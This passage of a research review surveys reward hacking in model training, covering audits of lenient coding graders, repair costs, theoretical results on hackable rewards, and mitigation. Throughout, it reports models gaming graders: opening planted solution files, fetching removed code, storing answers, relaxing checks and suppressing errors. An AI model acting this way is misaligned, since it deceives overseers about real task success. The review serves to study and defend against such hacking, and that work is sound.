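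The tests were identical in every row. Each run of the stronger attacker with the excerpt found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but not always the same ones, and the three runs together found 35, or 71%. Whether a grader accepts some wrong solution depends only on the task, but whether anyone finds that solution also depends on how capable the attacker is, what it can see and how often it tries. A hackability rate therefore reflects both the task and the attacker, and Rajan recommends that anyone reporting one name the attacker and repeat the run.

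In a training run, the relevant attacker is the model being trained. It doesn't see the reference solution, which makes it harder to deliberately write wrong solutions that pass. But it gets far more attempts, 16 each time a task comes up in Xiaomi's run, and it improves as training goes on. An audit by a weaker model with three tries per task can easily underestimate the rate.

Rajan told the attacker to cheat, so those rates also don't measure how readily a model cheats without being asked. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting a folder containing the solution and tests in 89 terminal tasks and recording every access to it. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, the rate fell to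 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but rose to 59.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't include any other kind of cheating.

Benchmark results can partly confirm an audit, since a task with weak tests should have an unusually high pass rate. Across 134 public submissions, Rajan found that models passed the tasks Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in one run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty rating. Most of that gap arose because the hackable tasks were ones that a model could pass at all, whether honestly or by hacking. After Rajan allowed for this and pooled the three attacks, a modest difference remained.

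### Repairs that reject the right answer

Repairing a hackable task requires a test that rejects the wrong solution and still accepts the right one. Rajan had a language model write such tests and ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Rajan examined six failures from another run and found a bug in each test, such as a repeated argument or an assertion of the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding one of these tests to a task with a lenient grader would have made the task impossible for any honest solution to pass.

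Running a test on the reference solution takes little effort and catches this kind of mistake, but it doesn't show that the test rejects the wrong patch. Rajan's first design used a language model to judge that. Rajan later ran the tests and could settle 61 of the judge's favourable verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In the run with no check against the reference solution, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

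Rajan's own program also had two faults that raised no error. It looked up patches in a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 target patches weren't the verified ones. When a patch applied only in part, a script dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. An auditing program is a kind of grader, and both faults match questions on the list for graders: whether a verdict can come from an earlier version of the code, and what happens when a result is missing.

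After these corrections, the repairs were much more successful. Rajan later confirmed 324 wrong fixes in one training set and, for 290 of them, obtained a test that accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong fix. Zhong and colleagues found that such a test can still reject other valid solutions.

### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

A hackable task does no harm in training if the model never submits a wrong solution to it. Rajan therefore also examined solutions that had already earned a reward. One set came from SWE-smith, a project that released 5,016 attempts used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The project had kept each attempt because its patch passed the task's tests.

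Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, alongside the reference solution. About 61% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the problem description mentions. A language model judged 60 of those 169 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes and most of the others to be harmless, since they differed in things like ordering or formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch followed the description more closely than the reference solution did.

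| Training data | Rewarded attempts checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

The wrong fixes included a login service that no longer required an encrypted connection and a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries. In two of the Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work that developers had submitted with the fix, so a patch could ignore the problem and earn the full reward. A reviewer who checked that each requirement in the description had a test would have noticed this without running any code.

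No person labelled these cases. A second model reviewed the SWE-smith cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. The share of wrong fixes is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how the two reviews are combined. Rajan also left out patches identical to the reference solution, so the share among all rewarded attempts is slightly lower.

The work was cheap. Generating Sonnet 4's patches cost $1.43 in model fees. The attacks with Sonnet 5.5 cost $10.18, and the comparisons with the reference solutions cost another $4.18. Checking the SWE-smith attempts cost $45.88, or about five cents each.

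### Whether leaky tests harm the trained model

In the one controlled experiment on tests that people really use, any harm to the model from rewarding wrong programs was too small to detect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two groups of five copies of a small coding model for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python problems. One group earned its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a larger set, about 105 per problem. Zhang fixed the analysis plan in advance and scored every copy on other problems with the larger kind of test set.

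The group trained on the stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The leaky tests still inflated the reward by 8.37 points, so the training curve looked better than the model was. Two other small models also stayed within the limit Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang argues that the leaky tests selected mistakes the models already made. The models wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before any training. A right program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so training usually doesn't push the models towards the wrong one. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones didn't grow, even in a run twice as long.

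This is reassuring only for similar conditions. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were a few lines long. Training added only about 1.6 to 2.9 points in the main experiment, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been a good part of the gain. A larger model on a long task can find a wrong solution that scores far higher than its honest attempts, and then the reward does reinforce that solution.

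The experiment also tested whether an audit before training can predict where the reward will go wrong. Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Ranking the problems by this count closely matched ranking them by wrongly rewarded answers during training, with a correlation of 0.80. On problems that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Only about half of these failing answers were really wrong, and in many other cases the fault was in the larger test set. Few designers will have a hundred spare tests per task, but those who do can learn which tasks to repair first by sampling answers before training.

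### What a large repair costs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. The team first repaired the set-up of 40 tasks, and engineers revised 387 that an automated check had flagged. Two audits followed. In the first, a language model compared each task's description with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a person reviewed what it flagged. In the second, strong coding agents attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was due to the agent or the task.

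The reading audit flagged 161 tasks. The second audit flagged 54, of which 39 were new, because some defects become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Twenty-three engineers then spent a total of 404 hours examining every flag, or about two hours per flagged task. They concluded that the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks were mistaken.

By the end, the team had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

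| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't mention | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Description and tests contradict each other | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Grader or environment decides the score regardless of the solution | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
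| Tests check too little | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

The two audits used different methods, but both appear to have missed many unstated requirements. Of the 119 repairs to descriptions with an unstated requirement, only 25 came from flags that the engineers had confirmed. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole set, though some of those may have been harmless clarifications.

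To check each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the edited description alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In the finished set of 642 tasks, the reference solution always passes and an empty submission always fails.

Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution. One of these solutions was a table of the queries in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was correct. The engineers' method explains much of this. Having a second person solve the task and running the reference solution show whether the tests are too strict, but not whether they are too lenient. The engineers also wrote no new tests, so when they noticed that a task's tests checked too little,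 they nearly always discarded the task.

### Damaging a correct answer

An attacker looking for shortcuts a model might take can miss that a grader doesn't check part of the answer. Rajan therefore used a program to damage the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways instead, such as adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values with blanks. The program then ran each of the 780 damaged versions through its task's grader.

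Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so the solution columns could be empty. The earlier attacks had failed on all five of these tasks. A more persistent agent, which had up to an hour per task, also failed on the four it finished.

The method works without a language model or a guess about how a system might cheat. The idea is the same as altering one entry in the record of a successful delivery and recalculating the return. Before training, it can be run on any task that has a reference output.

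### Attacking until nothing succeeds

Xiaomi's team used a dedicated model, which it calls a hack agent, to look for exploits in its environments before training. The team gave the agent examples of cheating from early experiments, and the agent found many other exploits that the team hadn't seen and its cleanup didn't cover. The team fixed these, ran the agent again, and found more. It tracked the share of hackable environments across cleanup rounds and stopped only when the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

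By that rule, the share has to reach zero in the last round, but this establishes zero only for this particular agent. The developers evidently didn't treat it as a guarantee, since they kept auditing attempts throughout training. Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts for both of Xiaomi's models during the whole run.

Two per cent could still mean up to 500 attempts per training step, if the share refers to all of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each step. Before training, Xiaomi's team showed the model corrected examples of its own cheating, and during training it set the reward to zero whenever its grader confirmed a case. The report includes no run without the cleanup before training, so it is hard to say how much of the low figure that cleanup explains.

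The grader counted an attempt as hacking when evidence confirmed that it had relied on an external or leaked answer. Rajan's 6.9%, by contrast, measures wrong fixes that got past weak tests. Xiaomi's team also saw models trained without the extra grader increasingly use milder workarounds to pass the tests, relaxing input checks or suppressing error messages.

### Three hundred and five fixes after the audit

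Zarov and colleagues came closest to directly testing audits done before training. They audited their environments before launch, trained a model on 147 of them, and kept auditing during training. Every one to three days, they reviewed 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Over the run, they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

The auditors concluded that training the model exposed defects more thoroughly than any other check they had, and that many classes of defect were first found in the model's sessions rather than in code review. The most widespread defect, found in 60 repositories, was an environment that returned part of the reference answer to the model. This usually happened by accident, through feedback after a failed attempt, data attached to a tool's result, or an error message that the designers had included so that the model could try again.

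Agents often found a way around repairs. In one set of coding tasks, the team removed the solutions from the version history, but a later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the missing code from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another environment, the grader altered the practice programs slightly to catch agents that had stored the answers. One agent recognised the altered programs anyway and scored 1,247, when the best honest score was 289. The fixes that lasted addressed the general requirement, for example by having the grader generate new programs each time it graded an agent.

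Not all 305 fixes were for problems the first audit missed. The team added many public environments only after training had started, and some of the fixes may have been to those environments. Other fixes repaired earlier ones that had blocked honest work.

### Which of these defects the completeness questions ask about

Zarov and colleagues sorted the defects by mechanism and counted the repositories with at least one fix of each kind. The next table regroups the defects by whether the completeness questions would have led a reviewer to them. The grouping is inferred from short descriptions, and someone who knew the individual fixes might classify some defects differently.

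| Do the questions ask about it? | Defect | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Sessions lost to memory limits, stalled servers and similar failures | 49 |
| | The grader scores repeat submissions again | 48 |
| | An input that the grader can't score ends the episode | 24 |
| | Several agents interfere with the same files, counters or graders | 24 |
| | A language-model grader times out or gives no verdict | 11 |
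| Only with an adversary in mind | The reference answer appears in feedback, attached data or errors | 60 |
| | An existing program does work that the model should do itself | 15 |
| | The model can recover the solution from files, history or the network | 14 |
| | The submission contains stored answers to the public examples | 2 |
| Hardly at all | A constant or trivial answer earns much of the score | 16 |
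| | The reward favours the wrong behaviour, such as passive play | 11 |
| In part | Wrong grading and tasks that nobody can pass | 34 |
| | Honest work blocked, or results hidden from the model | 23 |
| | Unstable task lists and empty prompts | 3 |

The categories overlap, with counts totaling 334 for only 114 repositories, so adding the counts doesn't give the share of defects that the questions cover. The figure for repeat submissions includes every environment that adopted a shared fix, even if no model had exploited the problem there.

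Engineers of control software would recognise the first group. Leveson's criteria cover what happens when an input is missing, when it arrives twice and when two rules apply at once. A reviewer who asked how many times the model can submit, and which submission counts, would have had a good chance of finding that nobody had decided. It is less clear that this kind of review would have caught the lost sessions. Asking what happens after a crash reveals that it earns a zero, but not that a server will run out of memory.

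The leaks are harder to match to one of Lutz's questions. The last question, about lost inputs, comes from a field where sensors fail by accident and nothing in the system tries to get around them. In the version for coding tasks, the question is whether the model can read or change the tests, the answers or the scoring program, which covers the 60 repositories. But a designer could have answered "no, the answers are on a separate server" and believed it, even while error messages contained them. To answer usefully, the reviewer has to list every channel through which text reaches the model and assume the model will search all of it for clues. Zarov and colleagues' list includes feedback, error messages, shared files, version history, the network and whatever the model remembers from its earlier training.

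The questions on the list don't catch tasks that reward constant answers, because nothing is missing from the specification. In one environment, the model had to write a graphics driver, and in 93% of the visible test cases of one kind, the correct result was for the driver to report a failure. The three highest-scoring drivers scored between 0.71 and 0.76 and got about 80% of their points by always reporting a failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37. Every case had a correct rule, but the mixture of cases was faulty, and no question on the list covers that. The closest question is whether a trivial change can earn partial credit, and a reviewer might well have tried an empty submission, seen it fail and moved on.

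A designer can still find most of these before training by running a few trivial strategies through the grader. Zarov and colleagues now require a score of about zero for submissions that always pass, always fail, return nothing or repeat one answer. Some cases need a less obvious strategy. In an environment with valid and invalid cryptographic examples, a constant answer earned nothing, but a simulated coin flip would have scored about eight times as much as a partly working program. Knox and colleagues' comparison of whole episodes is better than any question about gaps for detecting poor reward design, such as a reward that gave losing play as much as winning play.

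The detection rate of the audit before launch can't be calculated, because Zarov and colleagues don't count what it found. If it had led to 100 fixes, it would have caught about a quarter of all known defects (100 of 405), and if it had led to 700, about 70%. Even if the count were known, the total would include only defects that came to light within 200 training steps of one model.

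## Defects that a completeness check cannot reveal

A more thorough audit before training would have caught some of the defects that Zarov and colleagues found later, but no review of the written reward would have caught the others. Reviewers may never think of the outcome that matters, and a small omission can do a lot of harm once a system optimises hard for everything else. The harm also depends on the learner, which neither the reward nor the task specification describes.

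### An outcome nobody thought of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. Alice trains a program to recognise dirt, grass and targets, and bases the reward on its output. Later the robot comes to lava, which the program was not trained to recognise. The program returns a meaningless label, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

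Alice's reward would pass most of the checks described so far. Every terrain on her list has a value, no two rules conflict, and people would agree with its ranking of any two trips over dirt and grass. A reviewer who altered details in the record of a good trip would also miss the problem with lava, because the record contains none.

Hazard analysis may do better, since someone who asks how the robot could be destroyed may well think of ground that burns or gives way, but it can only cover dangers that someone on the team can imagine. The question about out-of-range readings can help even if nobody thinks of lava, because answering it means specifying the reward for terrain that fits none of the known types. Alice could add an "unknown" type, as Leveson requires for variables that describe the outside world, and penalize it. But her program would then have to classify lava as unknown rather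 than as a target.

### Staying uncertain where the designer never looked

Inverse reward design leaves the gap in the written reward and changes what the system does with it. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants. It has four steps:

1. Assume that the designer wrote a reward that works well in the training environment. If *v* is the written reward and *w* the true one, then *P*(*v* | *w*) is proportional to exp(β × *G*), where *G* is the expected return, scored by *w*, of a system that optimises *v* in that environment. The constant β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.
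2. Use Bayes' rule to turn this around and calculate how probable each candidate for *w* is, given *v*.
3. Keep the remaining uncertainty. Candidates that differ only in the value of lava explain Alice's choice equally well, because her training environment had no lava.
4. Draw a sample of candidates and choose the route that does best under the worst of them.

Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 8 steps. The sample contains three candidate reward values for lava.

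| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximised the average would cross the lava despite its uncertainty. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

In simulated landscapes where 5% of the squares were lava, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. The method also worked when the robot had no lava signal and only 50 raw sensor values for each square, because lava produced unfamiliar values. When the robot received labels from a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, every method did much worse.

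The delivery robot could benefit in the same way if it records the weight on its platform. If the parcel never fell off in the designer's test episodes, the robot would remain uncertain about the value of an empty platform and avoid routes where the parcel might fall off.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty about the true reward to decide when it should question the designer. They tested inverse reward design only with simulated designers and rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method requires a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. It also requires information about the environments the designer had in mind, which a reward form could easily record. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies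 a related idea during training, by optimising against a set of plausible rewards instead of one.

### What happens to everything left out

Designers often know that an outcome matters but leave it out of the reward because they can't measure it or consider it too minor. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse how a system then affects the omitted outcome. In their model, people always prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and the written reward includes only some of the attributes.

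The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the reward includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

For example, suppose a delivery robot divides 10 units of effort between speed, *x*, and care with the parcel, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. The true value is √*x* + √*y*, but the reward is only √*x*.

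| Speed, *x* | Care, *y* | Written reward, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The robot eventually puts all its effort into speed, for a true value of 3.16 when 4.47 was possible. But as speed increases from 1 to 5 units, the true value rises with the reward, so early test runs would suggest that the reward works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender with four attributes, whichever two the reward includes.

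The paper's second theorem gives two conditions under which the result becomes arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least *u* must be compact for every *u*.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot's loss is limited because care can't fall below zero. With a true value of −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), where each further unit of shortage lowers the value more than the last, an equal split is worth about −0.01. Maximising *x* alone gives about −1 if *y* can fall to 0, −148 if it can fall to −5, and −22,000 if it can fall to −10.

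A reviewer checking for missing attributes will find *y* only if they think of it. Based on the model, one way to search is to ask what else uses the time, space or money that the rewarded outcomes need. The theorems don't cover an outcome that takes no resources to preserve.

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the reward doesn't mention. A robot that starts with 1 unit on speed, 5 on care and 4 unused would then spend the spare units on speed, raising the true value from 3.24 to 4.47. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed.

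Another remedy is to update the reward as priorities change. At *x* = 1, an extra unit of speed is worth more than the unit of care it replaces. At *x* = 5 the two are worth the same, so that is when to stop or rewrite the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep improving the true value, provided that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. But whoever updates the reward has to watch *y*, so this remedy helps with outcomes that are hard to write into a reward, but not with those nobody has imagined.

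### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a reward can leave things out and still be safe to optimise. The paper calls a written reward and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with no ties.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A written reward that gives 1 only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, although it omits the kitchen. Because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, omitting it can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it.

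That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and does so with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The written reward gives the first robot 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy under consideration exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all those policies the same return. The result applies when the environment has a finite number of states and actions, the reward for a step doesn't depend on earlier steps, and the set of policies contains an open set. The last condition means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without taking the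 policy out of the set.

The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with any discount applied. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward therefore has a single direction in which its return rises fastest as the frequencies change. If the two rewards have different directions, some small shift in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because that set still leaves room for small shifts.

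For a finite list of policies, an unhackable reward that differs from the true one does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this result, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. It also extends the negative result to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, a simulator that doesn't rank a large set of policies exactly as the real world does will essentially always reverse the order of at least one pair.

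A reviewer therefore cannot expect to certify an incomplete reward as unhackable. Language model training is close to the situation in the theorem, because the models choose words by probability and training adjusts those probabilities in small steps.

Calling a reward hackable is a very weak criticism, because it only takes one pair of policies that the reward ranks in the wrong order, even if training would never come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so a reward that ranks that behaviour too low does little harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the resulting policy will do well or badly.

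*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a written reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimising it gives a worse true result than that policy does. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it is hard to work out before training for anything much bigger than the delivery robot.

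The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a system that receives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to its goal. In simplified numbers, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but then occupies the system for 99 steps without reward, for an average of 1 per step. If the intermediate state mistakenly gives 5 per step, the system gets more reward by staying there forever. A reviewer who compared whole episodes would catch this error.

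### A learner that finds the gaps

A missing case in the A-7's requirements mattered only if the aircraft happened to encounter it, and the software did not search for such cases. In reinforcement learning, when an attempt happens to reach a gap in the specification and earns more reward, training makes that behaviour more likely.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes and scored them with both the written and the true reward. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

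In one traffic task, cars have to merge onto a highway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward high average speed. Small models merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the cars on the ramp never finished their journeys.

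Anyone who tested this reward on a small model would have approved it. A reviewer could still have found the fault on paper by calculating the average speed with a car parked on the ramp. Pan and colleagues introduced all nine flaws themselves, so their experiment shows how capability affects a known flaw, not how many flaws a review would miss. Of the five harmful rewards, one left out political consequences and another left out financial cost, both of which the missing-attribute check covers. The written and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where hacking occurred, so a positive correlation gives a designer little assurance.

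Newer experiments with language models support the link between training and hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained further with reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other, though their later training also differed in other ways. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's hacking rate from 3% to 17% on programming problems outside its training tasks.

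The link with capability is less clear. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. All the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores, but none closed it, and letting agents search for longer didn't reliably narrow it.

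This is consistent with the earlier experiment. Nobody trained these agents on the visible tests, and a weak model can fail the hidden ones because it can't write the program. Rajan told models to cheat and found that the stronger one broke more tasks. More capable models seem to be better both at doing the work and at finding ways around it, so the reward they train on matters more.

A designer who watches early training can be misled, because successful hacking may start later. The coding models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tried to cheat and failed for about 10 training steps, solved problems honestly until about step 25, and then began to cheat successfully. An inspection at step 20 would have missed the problem. The pattern was the same in five repetitions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar delay within a single session, in which models playing a series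 of word games often needed several games to find a hidden copy of the solution. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, provide the best evidence that the written definition doesn't determine the outcome. They recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and noted when hacking first appeared in at least half of the attempts. For the same starting model, this point varied greatly with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach it sooner. A completeness form for the reward and its task could have been filled in identically for all these variations.

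They fitted a simple simulator to 10 runs of a small model and used it to predict when hacking would become widespread in runs of a larger one. Its forecasts of the typical starting point were off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%. They could also train for 96.6% longer before hacking became widespread by choosing a better order for the problems. The method works only for a loophole that the team already knows about and can detect, so it complements a search for gaps but can't replace one.

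Repairing known gaps still helps when a learner looks for them. Thaman's simple changes to the test environments cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing the number of tasks models completed. A small amount of independent information can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward by satisfying an evaluator that did not have the correct answers. Late in training, the model's accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the questions prevented this.

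### What would have to fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare rewards with contracts and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, designers need ways to handle the gaps that remain after a check, and they could borrow several from contracts.

People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. The equivalent for a reward is a scheduled revision, which works if somebody notices what has gone wrong in the meantime.

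Designers may also weaken an incentive. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying teachers by test scores can draw effort away from teaching that is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a smaller reward for speed if considerate driving is hard to reward. But this works only if something else encourages considerate driving. Halving the reward for speed in the example with 10 units of effort would change nothing, because care earns no reward.

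*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the same economics to argue that the gaps will grow. It assumes that the number of qualities worth checking grows with the number of tool combinations a system can use, while the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since one test of the finished work can cover many combinations. But it fits one result from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the larger gaps between visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

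A court can decide what a contract implied. Xiaomi's extra grader did something similar when it withdrew the reward for confirmed cheating, even though the tests had passed. But unlike a party in court, a model in training can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work. The model in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, for example, learned to write wrong answers that its evaluator approved.

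Most gaps in human contracts never reach a court, because people know what others would condemn and avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will likewise require the system to predict how a community would judge an action that the reward doesn't mention, and to count disapproval against it. A fixed rule to protect vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical supplies for trauma patients, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred.

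They proposed this in 2018 as a research programme. A language model could now make such judgements as part of the reward, but the model would be another grader and need the same checks as any other.
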